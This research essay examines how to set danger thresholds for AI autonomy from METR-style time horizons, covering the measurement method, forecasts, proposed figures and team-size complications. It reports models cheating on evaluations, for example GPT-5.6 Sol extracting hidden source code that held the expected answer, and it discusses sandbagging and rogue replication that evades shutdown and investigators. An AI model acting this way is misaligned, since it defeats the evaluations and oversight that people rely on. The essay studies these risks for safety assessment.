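# Setting thresholds for dangerous AI autonomy by how long real projects take human experts

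## What it means to set a danger threshold in hours of human work

A duration threshold is a rule that treats an AI system as dangerous once it can complete, without human help, work that would take a human expert a stated length of time. If that length is one month, a developer would check whether its newest model can finish, alone, a software project that would occupy an expert full-time for a month, or about 167 hours of active work. If the model can, the developer must respond, for example by tightening security around the model's files or limiting who may use it.

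A rule like this needs a way to measure AI systems in units of human time. Kwa, West and colleagues, most of them at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supplied one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They extended the trend they had found and estimated that AI systems would pass the one-month mark between late 2028 and early 2031. They used the month as a forecasting milestone, and treating it as a danger level requires also arguing that some seriously harmful undertaking takes experts about that long. People who argue this usually point to a real human project, called the reference activity, such as a machine learning research project, a small online business or a multi-stage cyber operation.

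### The dangers behind the hours

Most duration thresholds serve one of two threat models, meaning accounts of how an AI system could come to do severe harm.

One danger is AI research automation, in which AI does most or all of the work of improving AI. AI systems might then improve faster than anyone could test or control them. METR's threat model sets the threshold at speeding up researchers more than tenfold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a different threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version's threshold is met when overall progress in capabilities runs at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The two figures are not directly comparable, because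 METR's is about the speed of researchers and Anthropic's is about overall progress. Making researchers ten times faster would not make progress ten times faster, since experiments also need computing power and time to run.

The other threat model is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of humans, and evade shutdown. Such a system would have to pay for its own computers or break into someone else's, which is roughly why the reference activities include an online business and a cyber operation.

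Hours of human work are a proxy for both dangers, a research speed-up and an escaped system. The proxy is attractive mainly because a developer can measure a model on test tasks before release, but can observe either danger only after that danger has begun.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which METR predicts the system will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

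METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues used 170, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from sample files how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip. The longest take around 30 hours. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, the new figures generally fell within the error ranges of the old ones.

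A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. So the "month of work" in a one-month threshold has to mean a month-long project of connected steps, not a large collection of small jobs.

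Next, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then computes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that suits quantities spread over a wide range. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead, so time horizons are based partly on estimated human times.

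Because these people are new to the task, METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a worker with little context, such as a freelancer or a new hire, could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

The AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. METR runs each agent six times on every task, and a program scores each run. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task required.

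All of this yields, for each agent, a long list of successes and failures, each paired with the human time of the task. METR fits a logistic curve to the list. If $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, the curve has the form

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by $\beta$ each time the human time doubles. Going from one hour to two therefore lowers an agent's log-odds as much as going from 100 hours to 200. The fitting procedure finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's record, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. The last step is to read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%).

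Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use the agents' release dates to estimate the horizons. It plots the horizons against the dates only afterwards, so the exponential growth in its well-known chart is a pattern in the results and does not come from the fitting.

### The success curve, with numbers

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes METR's curve in a form that is easier to calculate with:

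$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

$S(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The exponent $b$, which equals $\beta/\ln 2$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that $h$ is 40 hours and $b$ is 0.8. These values do not describe any particular system, but the slope is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.86. For a month-long task, $t/h$ is 167/40, or about 4.2, and $(t/h)^b$ is about 3.14. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1/(1 + 3.14), or about 24%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $(t/h)^b$ equals 1/4, which is about 7 hours.

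| Human expert time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 7 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 50% |
| 167 hours (a month) | 24% |
| 2,000 hours (about a year) | 4% |

The success rate falls slowly as projects get longer. A system with a one-week horizon is well short of a one-month threshold at 50%, but on this curve it would still finish about a quarter of month-long projects. To succeed on 80% of month-long projects, a system needs a 50% horizon of about 945 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. A threshold defined only as "can do a month of expert work" is therefore ambiguous by a factor of more than five unless it includes a success rate.

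The bottom rows of the table are less certain because they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Zhao discusses a rival proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each additional unit of time a task would take a human. With the same 40-hour horizon, Ord's curve gives about a 5% chance of success on a month-long task instead of 24%, and practically zero on a year-long one. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao replies that the success curve cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same slow overall decline (for any $b$ up to 1) even if every task had a constant failure rate.

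Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight-line assumption by fitting a flexible curve to the data. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring for long tasks, but METR's suite has few of them, so a prediction for a 167-hour project is an extrapolation with any curve.

### What a time horizon does not measure

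A time horizon expresses a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a system with a one-month horizon might finish a project that takes a person a month in days.

A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's working day, because the professional knows the project and most jobs involve working with other people and goals that no program can score. Agents also do worse on real work than on test tasks, though how much worse is a large, separate question. A horizon applies only to the field of work in which it was measured. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels, and expects horizons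 across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that an AI could run a business for a week.

The 50% is also easy to misread, because an agent usually succeeds or fails consistently on a given task rather than having an even chance on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Citing Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, Zhao reports that across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a single task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

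A system with a 50% horizon of one month would probably finish some month-long projects reliably and fail at others no matter how often it tried. Whether it is dangerous would then depend on which group the harmful project falls into, and the horizon does not measure that.

### Where horizons stood in late 2026

When Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

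By then the test suite was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, and did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. For a few months, then, nobody could have used the suite to tell whether a system had reached a threshold of a week or a month.

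METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises the result, drawing on reporting by The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite contains much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human times are estimates, not timings. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a work week.

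A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes only a little over two doublings, so if the pace holds, the 50% horizon will reach one month around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. The date is uncertain, partly because errors in human timing could shift every horizon up or down by a factor of about two, which at this pace would move the date about four months earlier or later.

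Automation of AI research may also become dangerous before models reach a one-month horizon. In early November 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, argued from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company had already passed its own threshold of doubled progress. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Cotra is right, progress doubled while the best public models had horizons of about a week. A one-month rule would have missed this unless Anthropic's internal models already had horizons several times longer than those of the public ones.

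## The argument from human duration to danger, and the figures proposed

Anyone who proposes a duration threshold relies on an argument with three premises. Let A be an activity, such as a research project or a cyber operation, and let D be a number of hours.

1. An AI system that can do A without human help is dangerous.
2. A takes competent people D hours.
3. An AI system whose time horizon reaches D can do A with the stated probability, such as 50%.
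4. Therefore, a system whose horizon reaches D is dangerous.

Premise 2 is the easiest to check, because researchers can time people or look up how long past projects took. Premise 3 assumes that A is about as hard for an AI system as test tasks of the same length. Premise 1 often depends on an unstated step. Running a small online business, for example, harms nobody, so the danger must come from what the same abilities would let an escaped system do.

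### An alarm or an all-clear

People use these thresholds either as an alarm, meaning that a system becomes dangerous once its horizon reaches D, or as an all-clear, meaning that a system is safe while its horizon stays below D. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs the all-clear, but the premises above support only the alarm. They don't rule out that a system with a horizon well below D could be dangerous through some other activity that takes less time.

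Concluding that a system is safe because its horizon is below D requires two further premises. First, every route to severe harm must include a connected piece of work at least D hours long, which nobody can establish by timing a single activity. Second, a system with a horizon below D must fail at that work often enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. On the illustrative success curve with a slope of 0.8, a system with a 20-hour horizon would still finish about 15% of month-long projects.

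The two uses also call for different evidence about D, because no single value of D is cautious for both. Suppose records of past projects suggest that A takes between 100 and 400 hours. To be fairly sure that a system can do A, an evaluator should wait for a horizon of 400 hours, but to be fairly sure that it can't, the evaluator should require a horizon below 100 hours. If AI agents do worse on real projects than on test tasks, an alarm will go off too early, while an all-clear will have some extra margin. A weak scaffold, or a model that deliberately underperforms, is mainly a problem for the all-clear.

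### METR's all-clear of November 2025

METR made a detailed all-clear argument in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It asked whether another six months of development at OpenAI might lead to rogue replication or speed up researchers more than tenfold. It looked ahead because either danger could arise inside the company before a model's release.

METR first measured the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and its 80% horizon at about half an hour. This was in line with the existing trend.

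An all-clear is unreliable if the measured horizon is too low, so METR looked for ways it might have underrated the model. Seven tasks seemed to be faulty, and dropping them raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing both gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR also set two projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. The model and an early version of it made a combined five attempts at each project, and all ten failed. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance but called its evidence on this weak. Several of these checks depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify.

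METR then projected how long OpenAI's horizons could become by April 2026. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's horizons had grown. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. It believed that most other ways of doing the calculation would give an upper limit below 20 hours. Throughout, METR assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough and no exceptionally large increase in computing power.

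METR argued that this level would not be enough for either danger. Agents would probably fail more than half the time at projects of over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it, or running a language model so that it survives hardware failures. The 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so agents would fail at more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR expected them to do even worse outside the test suite. Earlier agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

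AI cannot make research more than ten times faster if people must spend more than a tenth of the original working time reviewing and correcting its code, however quickly it writes. A tenfold speed-up therefore needs nearly full automation of engineering with very little oversight, and METR thought agents this unreliable would need more oversight than that. Rogue replication would require a system to acquire and defend its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to find it. METR thought such a system would have to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably.

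The 20-hour figure is the top of a projection that METR judged still too low for either danger. METR did not say at what horizon either danger would begin. Nor did it estimate how long any dangerous activity takes people, and its argument uses no timed reference activity. The argument is fairly convincing against a tenfold speed-up at 20 hours, but it gives little reason to rule out smaller speed-ups.

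### How the projection compares with 2026

If OpenAI's horizons had kept doubling every four to seven months from 2 hours 42 minutes, they would have reached roughly 4.5 to 6.5 hours by April 2026. The noisy February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that growth across the industry was closer to METR's worst case than to the ordinary trend. The comparison is imperfect because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR changed its task suite in January. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31.

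OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a more direct comparison, although it came out two months after the projection's date. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

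| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success instead of using the usual method had changed the estimate by only about an hour. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. But the interval reached 40 hours, so METR could not have used this measurement to show that the model was below 20 hours. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It said that none of the horizon figures was a robust measurement.

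According to Faisal's summary of METR's November 2026 update, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, twice METR's upper limit, although most of the human times behind that figure are estimates. The 2025 argument covered only six months, so this result does not refute it, but anyone who wants to conclude that current models are not dangerous needs a new argument about what systems at this level cannot do.

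### Where the month comes from

Kwa and colleagues needed a concrete horizon to forecast, and gave two reasons for choosing 167 hours, about a month of work. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had defined a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people on a task even when they have a month to do it. Ngo wrote that such a system would necessarily exceed people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Second, new employees become useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do.

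Both reasons are mainly about usefulness. Kwa and colleagues made the link to danger in one sentence, writing that a system with a 50% horizon of a month intuitively seems transformative and might be capable of catastrophic harm. They did not name a harmful project that takes a month. They also acknowledged that their forecast was about software tasks, whereas Ngo's definition is much broader. The onboarding figure is also imprecise, since the source they cited gives a range of a few weeks to more than a year.

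In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues also thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. If they are right, one of the two main dangers could be well under way before any system reached 167 hours.

One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that the paper's most important results were the growth rate and the date when the trend would reach a month. The author called speculation about the effects of months-long horizons "fraught", partly because most human projects of that length require collaboration, while every task in METR's suite is self-contained. So the month was mostly a convenient milestone, though some thought went into why it might be an important one.

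### The stricter month and the larger figures

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also used month-long tasks in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), but with a higher success rate of 80%. Greenblatt guessed that AI research might start speeding up substantially once AI systems reached that level. Greenblatt's median was about two more years after that until AI could do all research engineering, and then perhaps another three to 18 months until it could do all of AI research.

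Greenblatt's argument for focusing on a month is that people seem to use the same skills on a project of a few years as on one of a few months, while the skills needed for a week's work are not enough for either. Greenblatt therefore expected horizons to stop being very meaningful beyond a month at 80% reliability. This is a decent reason to stop measuring at a month, but it gives weaker support to the idea that danger starts at that point.

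Greenblatt's later estimates suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as its length. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt considered software projects whose results are easy to check and that need few new ideas. An AI system can write tests for such a project and keep improving its work until the tests pass, so it can recover from most mistakes. Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models on these projects at between a month and several years as of March 1, 2026, around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, horizons were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

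By March 2026, AI systems had arguably passed the one-month mark on one kind of software project. Greenblatt nevertheless put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. AI systems would probably have crossed a one-month threshold on these projects years before full automation.

The longest horizons in this debate come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's horizons to predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. The forecasters have to guess what horizon this requires. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked whether a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but there was no good data.

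According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then cut the requirement from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Eli Lifland, who works on the same forecasting model, uses 125 years. In a reply to readers published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed most of the gap to Kokotajlo's views that an automated coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it must do are shorter. The difference in task length is partly because the two forecasters count time differently when many people work in parallel. Kokotajlo also argues that the system only needs to handle tasks long enough for its own improvement to keep it ahead of the longer ones. Lifland does not fully follow this argument.

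Two people who built a model together and follow the same evidence therefore disagree by a factor of 125. Neither figure is close to being a measurement. METR (2026) published a simpler forecasting model whose author similarly suspected that the concept of a time horizon is too poorly defined to settle another input, the rate at which horizon growth speeds up.

A forum author proposed 2,000 hours, or one working year, as the minimum time horizon for catastrophe. The author thought that killing 100 million people would take many decades or even centuries of skilled labour, and chose one year as a cautious lower bound. The best systems at the time had horizons of about two hours, which seemed to leave a thousandfold safety margin.

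METR counts only connected work as one long task, so it is a mistake to treat the total amount of work as a horizon. A catastrophe could require centuries of labour without including any single task that takes a year. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, systems that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks it probably isn't entirely true, because dividing up a large project can itself be a long task.

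Anthropic's earlier evaluations used a far lower figure, with tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint. A checkpoint can reasonably be well below the level of danger, because it is meant to prompt a closer look before models become dangerous.

The table compares the other figures. It converts 80% horizons to 50% horizons with the same illustrative slope of 0.8 and counts a year as 2,000 hours. The conversion is very rough for the longest horizons.

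| Proposed figure | Rough 50% horizon | Proposed by | What it marks | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hours at 50% | 20 hours | METR | A level still too low for either danger | Argued, from a projection and expected failures |
| 1 month at 50% | 167 hours | Kwa and colleagues | A forecasting milestone | Mostly convenience |
| 1 month at 80% | 945 hours | Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | AI research may start speeding up | Judgement, with some argument |
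| 1 year, no success rate given | 2,000 hours | A forum author | The least that a catastrophe would need | Assumed lower bound |
| 1 year at 80% | 11,000 hours | Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | An automated coder | Personal estimate |
| 125 years at 80% | 1.4 million hours | Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | An automated coder | Personal estimate |

Much of this range comes from people proposing thresholds for different capabilities. METR's figure and the automated-coder figures could all be right, since a system might be too weak for a tenfold speed-up at 20 hours and still be far from replacing every programmer at 2,000. A more serious problem is that none of these figures comes from timing people on an activity that would be dangerous if an AI system did it.

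### Cheap attempts

Even a correct value of D might make a system seem safer than it is if the system can try many times. AI labour is cheap enough to make this realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost at about $144 an hour. So ten attempts could often cost less than hiring one person.

The system with a 20-hour horizon has a 15% chance of finishing a month-long project. If its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. A system with a horizon far below a one-month threshold would then be quite likely to finish the project if it could try repeatedly.

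The main reply is that attempts are not independent, since an agent's results on any one task tend to be consistent. In the extreme case, the system always finishes the same 15% of month-long projects and never finishes the rest, so it would still finish only 15% if it attempted each project ten times.

The truth is somewhere in between, and METR's 2025 assessment gives a rough idea of where. METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 28 minutes without those tasks. Choosing the best result in hindsight therefore multiplied the horizon by about four. METR warned that the composite was biased upwards because this method selected lucky runs and perhaps some that involved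 cheating. It also thought that nobody could get close to this performance with one attempt per task.

Someone allowed many attempts might get closer, if they can tell which attempt worked. A factor of four would raise a system's horizon from one week to one month, but nobody knows whether the same factor applies to tasks that long.

How much the objection matters depends on the consequences of failure. A system looking for a software flaw might be able to test thousands of exploits privately and need only one to work. A system hiding from investigators may not get another try. In research, someone has to notice that a result is wrong, and a failed experiment may have used a lot of computing power. According to a clarification of METR's time horizon results, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check.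 A 50% horizon is therefore a poor basis for ruling out danger from activities where failure matters little and success is obvious, and a more reasonable one where a single mistake can end the attempt.

### Help from people

Premise 1 concerns a system that works without help, but a system that needs a little help could be nearly as dangerous. In experiments for Redwood Research, Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for each of two large software projects, and later reminded the AI system of its priorities or told it to keep going. The system completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code quality was low. Greenblatt expected large further gains from 15 minutes of human advice every day or so.

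METR (2026) raised the same concern in its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting that the overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The best reply is the limit that METR used in 2025. If people still spend a fraction $r$ of the time the work would have taken them alone, the speed-up cannot exceed $1/r$. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires people to spend at most 10% of their former time, while a twofold speed-up allows up to 50%. This makes the reply much stronger against METR's tenfold mark than against a lower one.

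The limit on speed-up also depends on how much help the work needs. In Greenblatt's software projects, two hours of guidance and a month of daily advice would total less than 10 hours, against at least 500 hours of completed work. This ratio of about 2% would allow a speed-up of far more than ten times. The limit matters only for work that is harder to check or needs better judgement. When Greenblatt gave the system a difficult AI research task, it made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Most AI research is closer to this task than to the software projects, so METR's conclusion about a tenfold speed-up was reasonable for the systems it considered.

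The definition of rogue replication excludes human help, but a person who rented computers for an escaped system or opened accounts in its name could remove some of the hardest steps. METR left misuse by people out of its 2025 assessment, so its all-clear does not cover a system with human help.

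## Person-hours, team size and calendar time

The argument for a duration threshold relies on a single number, D, which is how long an activity takes competent people. When one person does the whole job, D can be measured by timing that person. For a team, "how long it takes" can mean at least four different things.

A project that occupies six people full-time for three months takes about 3,000 total person-hours, meaning everyone's active hours added together, or about 500 hours per person. Its calendar time is 13 weeks, including nights, weekends and any waiting for experiments to finish. Its longest serial chain is the longest run of steps that must follow one another. If the design takes 40 hours, building the largest component takes 80, fitting the components together takes 40, and testing and repairs take 40, the chain is 200 hours, and hiring more people would not shorten it.

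Someone who bases a threshold on this project could defend any figure from 200 to 3,000 hours. The last column of the table is based on a starting horizon of 40 hours, roughly the level METR reported in November 2026, and the assumption that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Meaning of "how long" | Six people for three months | Time until horizons reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest serial chain | 200 hours | 8 months |
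| Hours per person | 500 hours | 13 months |
| Calendar time | 13 weeks, or 2,184 hours around the clock | 21 months, if every hour counts |
| Total person-hours | 3,000 hours | 22 months |

The choice of quantity moves the date by more than a year, before any disagreement about how the project went.

### What METR's horizon tracks

A METR article by one of the time horizon paper's main authors describes a horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. This fits METR's rule that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since no problem depends on another and the longest sequence of dependent work is one hour. METR treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, because many people could divide up the text.

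METR's task times match the serial chain only approximately, because METR times one person working alone and does not subtract work that a helper could have done at the same time. If three hours of an eight-hour task could overlap with the rest, METR still records eight hours. This matters little for a task that one person finishes in a day. In the six-person project, though, the chain and the total differ by a factor of 15, and METR's rule doesn't specify how to count a partly divisible project.

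Waiting is easier to deal with. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a Meta framework that also grades AI agents by human task length, counts only active time and excludes passive waiting.

The human figure most comparable to a horizon is probably the time one competent person would need to do the whole project alone, which a team's records don't contain. It could be less than 3,000 hours, because a lone worker has no meetings, or more, because that worker would have to learn the specialities of six people. METR has tried to estimate this kind of figure by asking a language model how long a single engineer would take to make some programming contributions, even if several people had worked on them in parallel.

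METR's test tasks are self-contained, so they give little help with team projects. The same METR author asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace one person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no contact at all. The author says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves back-and-forth with a person. The suite also has no tasks that require settling a disagreement with a colleague or taking over someone else's half-finished work.

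A group of AI agents might not need a horizon as long as the serial chain. In the example, one agent could do the design and pass written notes to the next, so the longest single piece of work would be 80 hours. But dividing the chain helps only if someone can tell when a piece has gone wrong. On the illustrative success curve from earlier, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.8, an agent has a 50% chance at each 40-hour step and a 36% chance at the 80-hour step. With one attempt each and no checking, all four steps would succeed only about 5% of the time, compared with about 22% for a single 200-hour task. With reliable checks and easy retries, dividing the work could raise the success rate well above either figure.

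### Brooks's law and the cost of a larger team

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that six people usually can't do in one month what one person does in six. This complicates the use of person-hours as a measure. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need time to learn the project, and the people who already know it have to stop work to teach them. Some steps can't be divided. Communication also grows faster than the team, because $n$ people form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Doubling a team from six people to 12 raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66.

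Suppose each pair needs an hour of conversation a week. Each member of a six-person team then spends five hours of a 40-hour week talking, which leaves 210 useful hours across the team. Doubling the team to 12 leaves 348 useful hours instead of 420. Beyond about 20 people, adding another person reduces the total. Real organisations avoid this by limiting who needs to talk to whom, so the example exaggerates how much time large teams lose to conversation.

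Barry Boehm put numbers on the relationship in 1981 with the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which he fitted to 63 past software projects. In its basic form, for small teams doing familiar work, the formulas are

$$E = 2.4 \times K^{1.05} \qquad T = 2.5 \times E^{0.38}$$

$K$ is the size of the program in thousands of lines, $E$ is the effort in person-months of 152 hours, and $T$ is the calendar time in months. Because the first exponent is above 1, a program twice as long takes slightly more than twice the effort. For the most tightly constrained projects, this exponent is 1.20, so doubling the length multiplies the effort by 2.3. The second exponent is far below 1, so doubling the effort lengthens the schedule by only about 30%. Calendar time therefore reflects little of the difference in labour between a small project and a large one.

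The formulas give a schedule of nearly eight months, with two or three people, for 3,000 person-hours of ordinary software work. Boehm thought teams could rarely finish in less than about three quarters of the normal schedule, which would be roughly six months here. Six people could finish in three months only if the work were easier to divide than most programming, as a set of fairly separate experiments would be. An evaluator can't tell from the person-hours alone how easily a project's work could be divided.

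### Bun: 11 days instead of a team's year

Two software rewrites from 2026 show how person-hours, team size and calendar time can diverge when AI does most of the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the first, in which AI agents translated Bun, a popular toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied the AI model, so the account is not neutral.

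The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it and would have to stop fixing bugs and adding features in the meantime. The agents rewrote it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision.

Sumner does not give the size of the small team. If it had five people, the human version would have taken about 10,000 person-hours. Even at 16 hours a day for all 11 days, Sumner would have worked 176 hours, less than 2% of the team's total. At one stage 64 copies of Claude were working at once, and 64 copies running non-stop for 11 days would work about 17,000 hours. The real total was probably lower, partly because slow disks sometimes froze the work for minutes. Still, much of the gain in calendar time came from working in parallel and around the clock.

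Each stage of the project depended on the one before it. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents then took about two days to write the code and about 12 more hours to fix the errors that stopped it from compiling. Getting the tests to pass on every type of computer that Bun supports took more than half of the 11 days. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, a rate at which 535,000 lines would take seven hours. More agents could have shortened the writing, but nobody could test the program before it compiled.

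Even the calendar time depends on what counts as finished. The 11 days end when Sumner merged the new code into the main version. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that Bun's developers had still not published a release containing it by July 27, more than ten weeks later. Proposed changes from the project's bot awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. However, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic had been using the new version in its Claude Code product since June 17, so the rewrite was good enough for one large user within about five weeks of the merge.

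The human figure is even less certain, because nobody timed a team doing this work. The Pragmatic Engineer describes how rewrites that engineers expect to take nine months can take two years or more. COCOMO gives about 270,000 person-hours for a program of this length, roughly 27 times the five-person estimate, mainly because it covers designing and writing a new program, while Sumner's agents followed an existing one almost line by line. The number of lines in a program is therefore a poor guide to D unless the reference activity also specifies what the workers start with.

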